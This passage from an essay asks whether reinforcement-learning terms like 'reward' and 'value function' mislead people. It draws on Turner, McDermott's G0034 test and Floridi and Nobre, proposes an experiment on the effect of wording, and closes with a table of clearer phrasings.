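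This answer makes the category very broad. A cook may perfect a soup by tasting hundreds of versions, but the final recipe lists only ingredients and quantities and doesn't represent the soup as delicious. Likewise, a language model can finish policy-gradient training without containing any estimate of how good its options are. The case for a single kind of process is more convincing for systems that use value estimates when they choose, such as AlphaGo. On Haas's and Sripada's accounts, these systems share with animals a common scale for comparing different options.

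### Has the word misled anyone?

Turner's argument about what reward does is part of a broader complaint about names in AI. He thinks "reward" suggests something attractive to the system, and he also lists "value function" and "advantage function" as misleading. His list follows the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 advice to programmers who wanted to name part of a program "understand". McDermott told them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

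Replacing the term "value function" with an arbitrary name, such as "G0034", is a useful test of these claims. Nobody would conclude that a system holds things good because it has a G0034. The change mostly doesn't affect Haas's and Sripada's arguments, because they depend on what the quantity does.

*Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) describes a wider exchange of vocabulary. AI researchers borrowed "learning", "memory" and "attention" from the study of minds, while brain scientists borrowed "coding" and "information processing" from computing. In a language model, "attention" is a calculation of how much weight to give each word, and Floridi and Nobre consider its similarity to human attention negligible. Their examples don't include "value" or "reward", but they criticise neuroscientists who find brain areas that track the variables in reinforcement-learning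 models and then write as if the brain were running those calculations.

That criticism is fair where the only evidence is a correlation, since brain activity could rise with expected value for other reasons. But a similarity between two fields can be substantive even if one borrowed its words from the other. Neuroscientists found the match between dopamine and temporal-difference errors by recording from neurons, and it would exist even if the two fields shared no vocabulary.

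Floridi and Nobre give good reasons to suspect that borrowed words cause confusion, but their examples are only of words, and they don't show anyone reaching a false conclusion because of them. Turner's testimony is closer to evidence. He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours of work to misleading terms, and he says he has repeatedly heard people use such terms, talked to them, and found mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words. But he is only one researcher, and "value function" is one of many terms on his list. A reader objected that people can use "expectation" to mean a weighted average without thinking of anyone anticipating anything, and that critics should criticize bad arguments instead of words.

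The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, a report on one of Haas's talks, seems to draw a conclusion from the ordinary meaning of "reward". It points out that a reinforcement learner can give up immediate reward for a larger total, and infers that machines may already be better than people at delaying gratification. But people find this hard because they are tempted by what is in front of them, and a system whose discount factor is close to 1 has no such temptation to resist. The report is more careful about morality, saying only that *if* human morality depends on attributing value, artificial agents might be able to learn about it.

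Researchers could test the effect of the word by giving two groups of people the same description of a program, with "value function" in one version and "return predictor" in the other. They would then ask both groups whether the program cares about anything. If the first group said yes more often, the difference would be due to the word. A third version with "G0034" could show whether a meaningless name makes people overlook real similarities.

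### Clearer wording

Writers can clarify what they mean by "value" before the results are in. De Font-Reaulx does this well in a note on his slides, where he warns that his "basic value" isn't value in the reinforcement-learning sense and offers "true reward" as an alternative.

| Ambiguous | Clearer |
|---|---|
| The network values this position at 0.5. | The network predicts an average result of 0.5 from this position. |
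| The reward model encodes human values. | The reward model predicts which response these raters would choose. |
| The chatbot values honesty. | The chatbot usually tells users the truth, even when they would rather hear something else. |
| AI should follow human values. | AI should do what its users would want after careful thought. *Or:* AI should do what is morally right. |

Someone who believes that the network also represents the position as good can say so in a separate sentence, and give her reasons there.
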